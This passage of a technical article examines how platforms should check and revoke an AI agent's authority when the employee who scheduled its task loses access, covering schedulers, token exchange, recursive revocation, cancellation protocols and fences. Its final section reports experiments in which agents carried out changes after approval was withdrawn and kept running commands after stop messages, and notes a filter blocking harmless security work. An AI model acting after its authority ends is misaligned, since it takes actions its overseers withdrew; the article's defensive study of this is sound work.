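5. The agent acts, and its tools repeat the check immediately before the merge and before the post.
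6. If a check fails or the platform can't complete it, the platform suspends the task, saves the work and tells a named person.

The limit in step 4 extends the overlap that GitHub uses for a GitHub App's user tokens:

run's permissions = grant ∩ Dana's current permissions ∩ app's permissions ∩ company policy

If the platform left out the grant, the agent could merge any pull request that Dana can. If it left out Dana's permissions, the confused deputy problem would return. Company policy can also forbid actions that everyone involved would otherwise be allowed to take, such as merging during a release freeze.

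GitHub can limit a token to one repository but not to one pull request. The platform's merge tool should therefore hold the token itself and accept only the pull request and commit named in the grant. If the agent held the token, it could merge a different pull request in the same repository.

The platform should also check both of Friday's actions before starting either one. Otherwise the agent might merge the code and then be unable to announce it to the team because Dana has left the channel. Dana can decide on Monday whether the merge should go ahead without the announcement.

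To suspend a task, the platform cancels its next start and any retries, and discards the run credential. It keeps the pull request and commit, the test results, and the check that failed so that someone else can continue. It must notify someone other than Dana, who may no longer be able to read the message or act on it. The notice should identify the missing right without quoting the draft announcement, because the recipient may not belong to the private channel.

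### Dana is deactivated, demoted or restored

If the company deactivates Dana's account, the procedure stops at step 2, even if the agent's app tokens still work. Ideally, the platform would already have suspended all her grants on Wednesday. The check on waking is a backstop, and for a quarterly task it might come almost three months later.

If the company demotes Dana to read-only access, step 2 passes because her account is still active. In step 3, GitHub shows that she can read the repository but not write to it, so the overlap includes reading the code and posting to Slack, but not merging. The agent can still check whether the tests pass and add the result to the handover. It shouldn't post to Slack, even though Dana is still in the channel, because the message would announce a merge that hasn't happened.

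The hardest case is when the company removes Dana's access on Wednesday and restores it on Thursday. On Friday, every lookup gives the same answer as on Monday. Programmers call this an ABA problem. A value changes from A to B and back to A, so a program that compares only the first and last values misses the change.

The version number saved in the grant reveals the change because version numbers never decrease. Suppose Dana's access to the repository is at version 7 when she approves the task.

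| | Monday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can Dana write to the repository? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Current version of her access | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Version saved in the grant | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

On Friday the platform compares the grant's version, 7, with the current version, 9, and suspends the task because they differ. If Dana approves the task again, the platform creates a new grant with version 9.

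Dana should be asked to confirm the task even when she has all her access back, because the reason for the interruption may still apply. For example, the company might have locked her account after a suspicious login. If an intruder had scheduled a task on Monday, that task would resume once the account was restored. A colleague might also have taken over the release while she was locked out and decided not to merge. If an administrator removed her access by mistake, confirming the task takes her a few seconds.

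The number should track only the rights that the task depends on. Otherwise, a new job title could suspend all her tasks. Restoring her account must not reset the number.

If a lookup of current permissions doesn't include a version number, the company can instead mark the affected grants as revoked when it removes access, and leave them revoked when it restores access. This works only if the removal reaches the system that stores the grants. As a precaution, the platform could also search the company's audit log on Friday for any removal since Monday.

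### What existing schedulers check

GitHub Actions checks less than this. GitHub records one user account, the actor, as the person behind each scheduled workflow. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, a schedule depends on whether the actor's account is active and not on whether the actor belongs to the organisation:

- If the company uses managed accounts and its identity provider has deprovisioned the actor, the workflow won't run.
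- If the company has only removed a managed user from one organisation, the workflow still runs with that user as the actor.
- If staff use their own GitHub accounts, removing someone from the organisation doesn't stop the workflow either.

Suppose Dana uses her own account to schedule a workflow that will do a merge on Friday. The company removes her on Wednesday, and on Friday the workflow starts with her as the actor. The merge may well succeed, because the token belongs to the workflow run.

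Removing someone from a GitHub organisation is not a reliable way to stop their scheduled workflows, though some companies may still be relying on it. In 2024 a user on GitHub's discussion forum wrote, in *Scheduled actions in an enterprise*, that the documentation said a workflow stops once the person who last set its schedule leaves the organisation. GitHub's current documentation contradicts this.

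The actor may also be someone who had nothing to do with the task, because anyone who changes a repository's default branch becomes the actor for its scheduled workflows. If Dana made that change last year, disabling her managed account could stop schedules that her colleagues set up. Her own schedule could keep running after her account is disabled if her colleague Sam changed the default branch on Tuesday.

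GitHub sends notices about a scheduled workflow to the person who last edited its schedule, so Dana might be the only person to hear about a failure on Friday. GitHub's *Notifications for workflow runs*, in the edition for an older server version, adds that anyone who turns a disabled workflow back on receives the notices from then on. A missing run is only weak evidence that someone blocked it, because GitHub can drop queued jobs when its systems are very busy.

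CircleCI, another service for automating software builds, ties a schedule more closely to its owner's rights. According to its help page *Scheduled Pipeline Stopped Running After a Team Member Left*, a schedule stops if its assigned user leaves the organisation. It also fails if that user loses access to a required "context", a set of stored secrets, for example by being removed from a security group.

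For Dana's task this is much better than GitHub's rule, except that the schedule stops "silently". CircleCI says this is the most common reason a working schedule stops when nobody has changed its configuration. The company can fix this by assigning the schedule to another active user or to CircleCI's scheduling system, though the scheduling system may not work with contexts restricted by security groups. CircleCI also suggests using a machine account from the start, which prevents the interruption but removes the check on a person's rights.

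### What agent products do when the owner leaves

Scheduled tasks in Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, belong to one person's account. They use that person's connected GitHub and Slack accounts, so GitHub should refuse a merge Dana can no longer make herself. Anthropic doesn't count the saved prompt as approval for anything the agent does during a run. A run that stops to ask for permission waits until someone answers. Teammates don't share these tasks, so a task Dana can no longer open could presumably wait indefinitely.

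If a person's GitHub connection is missing or expired when a run is due, Anthropic skips runs for up to 72 hours. The task resumes automatically if the person reconnects in that time. Otherwise it turns off, and the person has to turn it back on. After a subscription pause, the owner always has to turn tasks back on. Unlike a version number, a time limit doesn't stop an old approval from taking effect again. Someone who reconnects GitHub after two days restarts the task without having to confirm that they still want it.

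Anthropic's run history could mislead whoever checks on Friday's task, because "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without reporting a failure. If the agent had no working Slack connection and never posted the announcement, that would appear in the transcript but not in the list of runs.

OpenAI's agents for businesses can use either the account of the person running them or an account that belongs to the agent. *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* recommends a service account for an agent that has its own account, and that agent should keep its access after Dana leaves. A builder can also connect a personal account and share the agent, which lets colleagues act through the builder's access. If Dana had done this, deactivating her Slack account would probably cut off the agent's access for all of them.

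OpenAI's guide doesn't state what happens to a schedule when its builder leaves. OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace* says that removed members lose access immediately, and that their projects and custom versions of ChatGPT pass to a workspace owner but go back to the member if they rejoin. It doesn't mention scheduled agents.

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, administrators can assign an "orphaned" agent to a new owner, and the old owner then loses access. Microsoft doesn't state whether the agent keeps running before anyone reassigns it. Agents also vary in whose permissions they use. A Microsoft notice republished by itelio announced a preview of triggers that run with the end user's credentials, starting 30 July 2026.

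GitHub's own agent can also work on a schedule. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced automations that can each read and write code in one repository, open pull requests and update issues. According to GitHub's *About automations*, anyone with write access to the repository can create an automation. A company should test whether an automation keeps running after its creator loses that access.

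The table compares the products whose rules are clearest. "Inferred" again marks an outcome that follows from the documentation but isn't stated in it.

| Product | The company disables Dana's account | Dana keeps her account but loses narrower rights |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | A managed user's schedule stops | The schedule runs after her removal from one organisation |
| CircleCI | The schedule stops if she is no longer in the organisation | The schedule fails if she loses a required context |
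| Claude Code scheduled tasks | Not stated | GitHub refuses what she can't do herself (inferred) |
| OpenAI workspace agents | She loses the workspace; effect on the schedule not stated | Depends on which account the agent uses (inferred) |
| Copilot Studio | An administrator can reassign the agent; effect on earlier runs not stated | Depends on whose credentials the trigger uses (inferred) |

### Ending the task or giving it a new owner

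When Dana loses her access, the company could end her tasks or transfer them to someone else. According to a commentary in SC Media, shutting down every agent a departing employee created might break a critical business process, but leaving unknown agents running gives attackers a hidden way in.

One reason to end the task is that only Dana authorized it. A successor may not know why she wanted the merge or what she meant to check beforehand. Ending every task is also easy to automate, since nobody has to judge each one. A transfer can also give the new owner access to more than the task. In Copilot Studio, a new owner with the right privilege can read all the agent's existing transcripts, and Microsoft (2025) says the new owner of a shared agent also gets the files the old owner uploaded. A manager who took over Dana's agent could end up reading messages from a private channel.

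The argument for transferring a departing employee's scheduled task is that much of what employees schedule is company work, which continues after they leave. If tasks stop whenever someone leaves, staff also have a reason to run them all from a shared machine account, and then no departure will prompt a review.

This dispute comes partly from confusing responsibility for an agent with authority to act through it. Microsoft requires every agent identity in Entra to have a sponsor, who decides whether to renew, extend or remove it. When a sponsor changes roles or leaves, Entra can automatically email the sponsor's manager and cosponsors and transfer the sponsorship to the manager. Dana's manager could then be responsible for her agent without having write access to the repository. Becoming the sponsor shouldn't allow the manager to authorise the merge.

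It is less clear what happens if a company doesn't set up these steps. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that a departing sponsor's agents then transfer silently, but the transfer is itself one of the steps a company can set up. A company that uses Entra should test what happens, because a silent transfer could leave someone responsible for agents they don't know about.

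The best arrangement is probably to end Dana's grant on Wednesday and keep her task suspended for a fixed period. If Sam can merge, he could adopt the task during that period by approving a new grant in his own name. If nobody adopts it, the platform deletes it.

A nightly backup shouldn't stop while the company looks for a new owner, so the company should approve such work in its own name from the start. Entra allows certain groups to sponsor an agent, so one person's departure needn't leave it without anyone in charge.

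### How often to ask for approval

Fresh approval takes someone's attention each time, and people who get too many requests start approving them without reading. The company in the 2024 GitHub discussion expected to manage one to two thousand repositories or workflows, and its representative said re-enabling schedules by hand wasn't viable.

Asking for approval only when relevant access has changed takes far fewer approvals than asking before every run. Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks that each run on 250 working days a year. Approving every run would take 250,000 approvals a year. If each task's owner loses a relevant right once a year, asking only then would take about 1,000.

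If Dana owned 40 tasks, her successor could get 40 of these requests in one morning and might well approve them all at once. The platform should group the requests by repository, show what each task does and when it last ran, and make it as easy to end a task as to keep it. Many of the tasks probably don't need a new owner, since many of the agents that Arrakis Security examined were dormant.

Product settings also affect the number of approval requests. OpenAI's workspace agents ask before every write action by default, but the builder can choose "Never ask" for an app. A builder whose agent runs at three in the morning may well do that, since probably no one will be awake to approve. Some apps also let the builder require approval only for specific actions, which would suit a merge better than always asking or never asking. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a second model allows or blocks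 many of the actions that would otherwise wait for a person, but this doesn't replace looking up Dana's current rights.

An approval also can't grant a missing right. In AgentBound, a person's approval can satisfy a rule that requires review, but it can't permit an action that the agent's delegated authority forbids. If Dana's manager clicks "approve" on Friday but has no write access, the merge should still fail.

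### What the agent read before Wednesday

Refusing Friday's credential keeps the agent from reading anything new in GitHub or Slack, but private messages and code it read on Monday and Tuesday may still be in its notes and in transcripts of earlier runs.

OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) says that a workspace agent keeps separate memory for each user in ChatGPT and for each channel in Slack, and doesn't combine the two. If Dana's agent made its notes while working in the private channel, they should stay with that channel after she leaves. But if it read the channel during one of her ChatGPT runs, the notes are in the agent's ChatGPT memory for her. She could presumably still ask for them on Friday, unless the company had also removed her from ChatGPT.

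Claude Code normally starts a new session for each scheduled run and downloads the repositories again, but the owner can still open past runs in full. If Dana loses access to the repository but keeps her Claude account, she may still be able to read code quoted in Monday's transcript.

The agent may have read thousands of messages that Dana was allowed to see but never opened, and it can search and summarise them long after she would have forgotten them.

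Deletion works best for exact copies, such as downloaded code and saved messages, because the platform can locate them. Summaries are harder to delete, since a single sentence can combine a private message with a public web page. Copies may also survive in backups. If Dana might get her access back on Thursday, the platform can block the material on Wednesday and delete it later. Similarly, some OpenAI workspaces keep a removed member's chats for a set period, such as 90 or 180 days, and restore them if the member returns in time.

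To block the right notes, the platform has to know where each one came from. It should label a note with its source when the agent reads the material, because nobody can reliably work this out later from a summary. If a note draws on several sources, only people who can read all of them should see it:

people who may read the note = readers of source 1 ∩ readers of source 2 ∩ …

A note that combines information from the private channel and the repository is then available only to people who have access to both. This can be too strict, because a harmless fact like "The release is on Friday" might come from a private message. Someone with authority over the channel therefore needs a way to clear such facts for wider use.

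Before the agent discloses a note, the platform should check the current rights of the person who will receive it, who may not be the task's owner. After Dana leaves the private channel, the agent can still share information from it with the channel's members, but it shouldn't share it with her. If Sam takes over the task and has never belonged to the channel, he shouldn't get those notes either. OpenAI follows this principle when it reassigns a removed member's project. The new owner gets the project but can't see the conversations and files that the member created.

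The platform should make this check before it loads old notes into a new run. Once a private message is in the model's input, it can affect anything the agent writes, and a filter that looks for the exact wording won't catch a paraphrase. OpenAI's limits on what an agent may request from a connected app have a similar gap. A builder can stop an agent from searching email for the word "confidential", but another permitted search can still return an email that contains that word.

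If a company discovers the problem late, logs may help it find out what happened. OpenAI's compliance logs record when an agent reads, writes or deletes its memory, and administrators can also get a trace of each run. They could use these to find any notes from the private channel that the agent read after Wednesday and check who received its answers.

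## Subtasks, queued jobs and actions already under way

Revoking the token that Dana's agent received on Monday may not stop everything the agent has set in motion. Suppose the company removes Dana and revokes the token at noon on Wednesday. By then, the agent has already done the following:

- It has asked a release agent, which several employees share, to update the changelog (a file that lists what has changed) after Friday's merge. It has also given the release agent permission to write to the repository.
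- It has put the merge in a job queue to run at 9:40 on Friday.
- It has traded its token for a second one that works on the company's build service, which turns the code into a finished program.

The release agent still has its instructions, the job is still in the queue, and the build service may still accept the second token.

### Tokens obtained with other tokens

The second token is a derived credential, which means the agent obtained it by presenting another credential. *RFC 8693* defines a standard way to do this in OAuth, called token exchange. The agent sends the issuer a token that represents Dana. The agent can also name the service it wants to use. If the issuer approves the request, it returns a new token for that service. In the standard's example, a web server exchanges a user's token for one that works on a backend service for one minute.

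The exchange doesn't invalidate the old token or create a "tight linkage" between it and the new one. An issuer may revoke derived tokens along with the original, but the standard doesn't require it. So whether Wednesday's revocation also ends the build token depends on the issuer's software and how the company has set it up.

Revoking the original token prevents the agent from exchanging it again, because an issuer must refuse an exchange if the token presented is invalid. But the build token derived from it may still be valid. If the issuer accepts derived tokens for exchange, the agent could exchange the build token for a third token after the revocation.

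Suppose every token lasts for a time L, and the agent makes n exchanges after the revocation, each just before its current token expires. Its access can then last for up to:

(n + 1) × L

With one-hour tokens, 45 exchanges would extend the agent's access from noon on Wednesday to 10:00 on Friday, which is after the planned merge. If the issuer never lets a new token outlast the one it came from, the limit is L, however many exchanges the agent makes. The standard lets an issuer take the old token's expiry into account but doesn't set this limit.

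The issuer can also include a refresh token with the new access token. Jones and colleagues expect this to be unusual, but allow it when an application needs access after the original credential has stopped working, for example because the user has gone offline. A task that runs while Dana is away is such a case, so a developer could reasonably ask for a refresh token, creating a connection that keeps working after Wednesday's revocation.

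The issuer of a derived token decides whether it identifies Dana alone or both Dana and the agent. If it identifies only Dana, the build service can't distinguish the agent from her. Naming both gives the company more control. If Dana keeps her job but no longer wants this agent to act for her, the build service can reject tokens that name them both and leave her other tools connected.

A company can test its own token issuer by exchanging a token from a spare account for a new one, revoking the original and checking whether the new one still works.

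### Revoking everything below a grant

Another approach is to record who passed each permission to whom, so that withdrawing one grant also withdraws the grants that depend on it. Griffiths and Wade worked out how to do this for System R, an IBM research database, in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (1976). A user who created a table could let other people read or change it, and could also let them pass that permission on.

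Their rule is that withdrawing a grant should leave the permission records as if the grant had never existed. This requires recursive revocation, in which the system withdraws a grant, then the grants that relied on it, and so on.

Write access to Dana's repository might have spread like this, with everyone allowed to pass it on:

| Time | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company | Dana |
| 2 | The company | Sam |
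| 3 | Dana | Her agent |
| 4 | Dana's agent | The release agent |

When the company withdraws Dana's access, she has no other source for it, so the system also withdraws the access she gave her agent at time 3. That leaves her agent without a source, so the system withdraws the access it gave the release agent at time 4. Sam keeps his access because it came directly from the company.

Circular permissions are harder to handle. Suppose the release agent passed write access back to Dana's agent at time 5. After the company removes Dana, her agent still appears to have access from the release agent. If the system accepted that grant as valid, the two agents would keep their access through each other, although neither could still trace it to the company.

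Griffiths and Wade solve this by comparing times. Dana's agent received its only remaining grant at time 5 but had already passed access on at time 4, so the earlier grant can't have relied on the later one. The system withdraws the release agent's access, which also removes the source of the grant at time 5.

Comparing times can produce odd results when there are two real sources of access. Suppose Sam had also given write access to Dana's agent. After Dana's removal, the release agent would keep its access if Sam had done this before time 4 but lose it if he had done it later. Griffiths and Wade call this "unattractive but acceptable" if the person who made the first grant doesn't mind what happens further down the chain of grants.

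For people who do mind, they propose labelled grants. Suppose Dana labels the access she gives her agent, and the agent passes it on under the same label. Withdrawing Dana's grant then also removes the access the agent passed on under that label, even if the agent has unlabelled access from Sam. The agent has to use the label when it passes the access on, so a company would want its platform to attach labels automatically.

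Sometimes a company wants the later grants to survive. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, added a second kind of revocation that leaves those grants in place. This might be useful when a manager changes jobs after giving a whole team its access. It would be wrong for Dana's task, because her agent would keep the access she gave it.

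System R also let work already under way continue. It checked a user's permission for a table once per transaction, which is a group of database commands that the system treats as one unit. Revoking the permission after that check had no effect until the transaction ended. This delay is tolerable when a transaction is short, but an agent's task can run for days.

### A worker that two people share

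Now suppose Sam has separately given the release agent write access so that it can update the version number for him. The release agent has one job from Dana's agent and another from Sam.

If the company cuts off everything below Dana, including the release agent, Sam's job fails even though he is still authorized to request it. If it doesn't cut off the release agent, Sam's job succeeds, but so does the changelog update that Dana's agent requested.

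Griffiths and Wade's method correctly withdraws the access that came through Dana and leaves the access that came from Sam. But the release agent still has both jobs and can still write to the repository. This makes it another confused deputy, because it can finish Dana's job with Sam's access.

According to Zhou and Zhang's (2026) survey of research on agent permissions, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a recent system called VERA also protects shared agents by letting them keep access as long as at least one independent chain of authority remains valid. Zhu and Wang argue that this doesn't settle what happens to work an agent accepted under the old authority.

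The company needs to know which grant each job relies on so that it can stop the changelog update and let the version number change go ahead.

### Asking another agent to stop

The company could also try to cancel the changelog job directly. Dana's agent may have assigned it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents use tools on other systems, or through Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for passing work between agents. Both standards have a command to cancel a task, but neither guarantees that the work will stop.

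Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a server has to acknowledge a request to cancel a task it recognises, but doesn't have to stop the work. After the acknowledgement, the task's status may still be "working", and may later change to "completed" if the work finishes before it is cancelled.

In Dana's case, the company's platform should keep the task's identifier after requesting the cancellation and continue checking until the changelog job reaches a final status. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 revision of MCP removed the command for listing tasks. Without the identifier, the platform could no longer use MCP to check whether the job finished, even though a program that requests a cancellation can delete its records of the task immediately, without checking the result.

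Cancellation is also uncertain for ordinary Model Context Protocol (MCP) requests, which don't create a separate task. Under the protocol, a server may ignore a cancellation if it has already finished the work or can't cancel it, and the program that cancelled the request should ignore any response that arrives afterwards. That response might be the only notice that the action succeeded, so a company investigating Dana's agent would want it logged.

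The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a cancellation command too. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for Google's version of the command, tells developers to expect no more updates about a cancelled task, "if supported". An agent that sends no updates may have stopped or may still be working. A2A is also designed to let agents work together without revealing their plans or tools, so the company may have no way to find out whether the agent has stopped.

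The protocols could hardly guarantee more, because a cancellation takes time to arrive, and by the time it does, the release agent may already have sent its change to GitHub. The agent may also have passed the job to another system that cannot cancel it.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that actions can still take effect after an agent framework (software for building and running agents) reports a cancellation or timeout.

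### Closing every path from one grant

Zhu and Wang propose a way to establish that no further action can take effect under Dana's grant, even if the release agent is still working on Sam's job. They call this state "root-scoped quiescence", where the root is the original grant of authority.

For Dana's task, the method would work roughly like this:

1. **Retire the current version of the grant.** At noon on Wednesday, the company's central record of grants moves Dana's grant from version 7 to version 8. In the same operation, it fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages that agents have already sent under version 7.

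2. **Stop new delegation.** Nobody can now use version 7 to issue another token or pass permission to another agent. Existing tokens and jobs still carry version 7, however, and services may still accept them.

3. **Install a fence at each service.** A fence is a rule that rejects every later action relying on version 7. It has to operate at the commit point, so that it also catches jobs the service accepted earlier. Services install their fences at different times. If Slack's fence goes up at 12:04, an agent could still post at 12:03. Slack would have to issue a receipt for that post, showing that it accepted the post before the fence.

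4. **Account for messages in transit.** Suppose Dana's agent sends a job to the queue just before noon. The agent then has nothing left to send, and the queue is empty because the job hasn't arrived. Both can truthfully report that they have no work for Dana. To avoid missing the job, the company gives every message a unique identifier and matches each one sent with a record that the recipient accepted it, rejected it or let it expire. Comparing totals isn't enough, because a lost message and a duplicate could cancel out.

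5. **Move shared work to a separate valid grant.** If a job could rely on either Dana's authority or Sam's, the system can switch it to Sam's. It first checks that Sam's grant is current and sufficient by itself. It then makes the switch in one operation, without changing what the job does or what it may affect.

The last step doesn't always apply. If a job needs approval from both Dana and Sam, Sam's grant isn't enough. Subtasks the job created don't move automatically either, because each needs its own valid authority.

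The company also has to decide whether Sam's write access to the repository is enough authority to continue Dana's changelog update. If it is, the system could move the job to his grant without his knowledge. It would be safer to require his instruction too, and leave the job suspended until he gives it.

### Quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate

After collecting the evidence, the method gives one of three verdicts:

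| Verdict | What the evidence shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every service has a fence, and the company has accounted for every job and message that relied on the old grant | The queue has rejected the merge, and the release agent has closed the changelog job |
| Not quiescent | At least one action or message under the old grant remains unresolved, or a service accepted an action after its fence went up | The merge is still waiting in the queue |
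| Indeterminate | There is no known problem, but some evidence is missing or contradictory | An outside agent acknowledged a cancellation and hasn't replied since |

If the merge is still in the queue and the outside agent hasn't replied, the verdict is "not quiescent", because one known problem is enough. Waiting longer doesn't turn either of the other verdicts into "quiescent". If the outside agent hasn't replied by Thursday, the company still doesn't know whether it will act on Friday.

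If a service reveals nothing, the verdict can only be indeterminate, unless there is already a known problem elsewhere. For example, two outside agents might each accept a job for Friday, acknowledge a cancellation and then send nothing more. One has deleted the job, while the other will still carry it out. The company receives the same messages from both, so any rule based on those messages must give both the same verdict, and either "quiescent" or "not quiescent" would be wrong for one of them.

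The company needs other evidence to tell them apart. The outside agent could let the company look up the job's final status or install a fence. An expiry time also helps if a service enforces it and the agent can't renew its access. For instance, an agent whose only credential expires at 13:00 on Wednesday can't use it to merge on Friday.

If none of this is available, the company can limit the damage by installing the fence at its own gateway, as long as the outside agent can make changes only through that gateway.

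### Testing whether a fence stops a late action

Zhu and Wang tested their method on a local system, with no real provider involved. The actions were only records in a file.

In the main comparison, a worker program scheduled an action under the old grant. The test program then told it to cancel. The worker acknowledged the cancellation and attempted the action anyway. The runs differed in what else the test program did after the worker had scheduled the action:

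| Response to the scheduled action | Runs | Result of the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancel the task and retire the grant, without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancel the task, retire the grant and install a fence | 2 | Rejected in both |

The fence stopped the late action by checking the grant's version when the worker tried to act. Retiring the grant had not stopped it, because the worker already had the authority it needed.

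The late action also failed in two runs with a fence. In one, the system restarted after installing the fence. In the other, a second process had loaded its information before the grant changed but had to read the current record before acting.

All 17 cases in the full test ended as Zhu and Wang expected. In one, work moved from the retired grant to a second person's current grant and could continue. In another, the system produced a receipt for each of the two actions it had accepted before the fence was in place. Two cases with missing evidence produced an indeterminate verdict.

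A separate program checked the test records, and its findings matched all 17 results. Zhu and Wang then altered some of the records to hide errors, for example by changing the order of events, and recalculated the digital fingerprints that would otherwise have exposed the changes. The program rejected all 44 altered versions.

These results are good evidence that the program follows its own rules, but they don't show how often real agents act after a cancellation, because Zhu and Wang built the worker to do so every time. Each run tests a fixed sequence of events, so the number of runs matters less than it would in a statistical study.

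To take part, a real service would need to install fences, list its unfinished work and keep reliable receipts. The company also needs a complete list of the ways an agent can act, because a forgotten deploy key could allow an unauthorised change even after a "quiescent" verdict.

A company can use parts of the method without all of this. For example, if its own platform runs the job queue, the queue can check the version of Dana's grant before starting the merge.

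### What revocation cannot undo

The effect of Wednesday's revocation depends on how far each action has already gone:

| Stage | Example from Dana's task | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent has drafted the announcement but hasn't sent it | Discard the draft |
| Accepted | The queue has taken the merge job but GitHub hasn't changed the code | Cancel the job if possible, and use a fence to block it if cancellation fails |
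| Committed | GitHub has merged the code | Reverse the merge with a new change |
| Disclosed | People in the private channel have read the announcement | Delete or correct the message, and limit any harm from what they learned |

Griffiths and Wade's recursive revocation restores the permission records to what they would have been without the grant, but it doesn't restore the data. If someone deleted rows from a table while they had permission, those rows stay deleted after the system revokes the permission.

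Sometimes the company also can't tell whether an action was committed or only accepted. Suppose Dana's agent sends the merge request at 11:59 on Wednesday and loses its connection before GitHub replies. Zhou and Zhang warn that retrying an action with an unknown outcome can repeat it, so someone with current access should check the pull request first. If GitHub didn't merge it, Dana's agent no longer has the authority to try again.

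Once an action has taken effect, the company may be able to offset it with a new one, called a compensating action. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem developed this idea for long database transactions in 1987. In their approach, known as a saga, a developer divides the transaction into steps and prepares a compensating action for each. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order.

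If Dana's agent had merged the code and posted the announcement, someone would correct the announcement first and then reverse the merge. Neither correction would restore the original situation exactly. The repository's history would normally still show both the merge and its reversal, and colleagues may already have copied the code.

Compensation needs its own authority, so Dana's agent can't reverse the merge on Friday using the access she lost on Wednesday, even just to clean up. Sam could authorise the reversal if he can still write to the repository. Zhu and Wang likewise treat compensation as separate work and leave it out of their quiescence verdict.

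The company also has to decide whether an action needs compensation. Dana's removal isn't a reason to reverse a merge that took effect on Tuesday, but an action that a service accepted after her removal and before the service's fence took effect warrants review. A reviewer could use the receipts from that period to find such actions.

Compensation works best when the original action has a clear opposite and little else has happened since. Once customers have used the merged code to place orders, reversing the merge won't correct those orders. A refund can return a customer's money, but it can't recover a sale the customer lost while the money was missing.

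Disclosure is the hardest to compensate for because the company can't make people forget what they have read. It can sometimes make the information useless, for example by changing a password that the agent posted. If the agent posted confidential product plans, deleting the message only prevents more people from reading them there.

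## What language models do when permission is withdrawn mid-task

The safeguards described so far work outside the language model, in services, gateways and the agent's platform. They would matter less if a company could rely on the model to detect on Friday that Dana had lost her access, and to leave the pull request alone.

In experiments, the strongest models nearly always held back when they were told that an approval had ended. When they weren't told, they usually went ahead, sometimes even when they could have found out by checking.

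### Changing the approval while the agent works

Santos-Grueiro gave agents 18 tasks that each ended in a lasting change to a local service. The agent read the relevant records, prepared the change and then made it. Its standing instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions it was based on still held.

When the agent's first preparation or write step finished, the test program withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on, such as the version of a record or whether the run was still active. The agent then worked under one of three conditions:

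- **No signal.** It had only its ordinary tools for reading and writing.
- **Notice.** The result of the preparation step included a factual statement of the change.
- **Status tool.** It could look up its current authority at any time, but received no notice.

Each task was tested with two different changes, giving 36 runs per condition for each model. The services didn't run their own checks, so any change the agent attempted went through. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed its task without authority, and the last column shows how often it used the status tool after the change.

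| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs with a status check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's filter against cyber misuse, which also catches harmless security work, blocked 107 of its 288 runs across the whole study. The filter blocked every run of three tasks and none of six others, so Fable's results cover a different mix of tasks and can't be compared directly with the other models' results. Runs where nothing changed were blocked about as often, so the lost approval probably didn't trigger the filter.

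The "no signal" column makes the models look worse than they deserve. In 22 of the 36 runs, an approval was withdrawn or a run was cancelled, and the ordinary tools couldn't reveal either, so an agent that finished the task couldn't have known it was acting without authority. Dana's agent is in the same position if it can read only the pull request.

The other 14 changes were visible to an agent that checked again, but that was not enough to stop the models from completing tasks without authority. GPT did so in 8 of the 14 tasks, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 that its provider answered.

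### Why a notice works better than a status tool

A status tool helps only if the model calls it after the approval has ended and before making the change. If nothing looks unusual, the model has little reason to call it then. A notice in the preparation result doesn't depend on an extra call, because the model processes that result anyway before its next step.

GPT used the status tool in almost every run, and its unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet used the tool in only 12 of its 36 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell from 30 to 22. It also made unauthorised changes in two runs where it didn't finish the task, but made none in the remaining 12. This is the same as the number of runs in which it used the tool, so its problem seems to have been failing to check.

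That explanation doesn't fully account for Fable's behaviour. Fable checked in 13 of its 27 runs but made unauthorised changes in 18, so at least four runs included both. In those runs, it may have checked only after making the change.

A notice can also come too late. Qwen sent the final change together with the preparation request in 12 of its 15 unauthorised completions, so it acted before any notice could reach it. To exclude such cases, Santos-Grueiro compared pairs of runs in which the model behaved identically up to the change, but only one run received a notice in time. Across 73 such pairs, GPT, Fable and Sonnet completed the task without authority in 61 of the runs without a timely notice and none of the runs with one. Gemma did so in all 32 of its runs without a timely notice and in 8 of those with one.

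These are good results for the three strongest models, but they come from a single-author preprint that used a small set of synthetic tasks, each run once per condition. One failure in 36 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of around 14%. The prompt also stated that approval had to remain valid, and Dana's instruction on Monday included no such rule.

An experiment with older models suggests that a notice may do much less in other conditions. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to run a routine health check on a server. After its first or second command, the agent received a message telling it to stop and return control to its operator. All 20 agents that received this as a separate message in the conversation mentioned it, but none of the 20 that received it at the end of a command's output did. None of the 40 agents stopped,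 and they ran about 2.5 more commands on average.

The age of these models may explain much of the difference. The instructions may matter too, since the task Munirathinam describes covered only the health check and included no rule about when to stop. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs on the same setup, so models of that period varied widely. A program that ended the agent's run as soon as it detected the stop message worked in all 120 tests, across six models.

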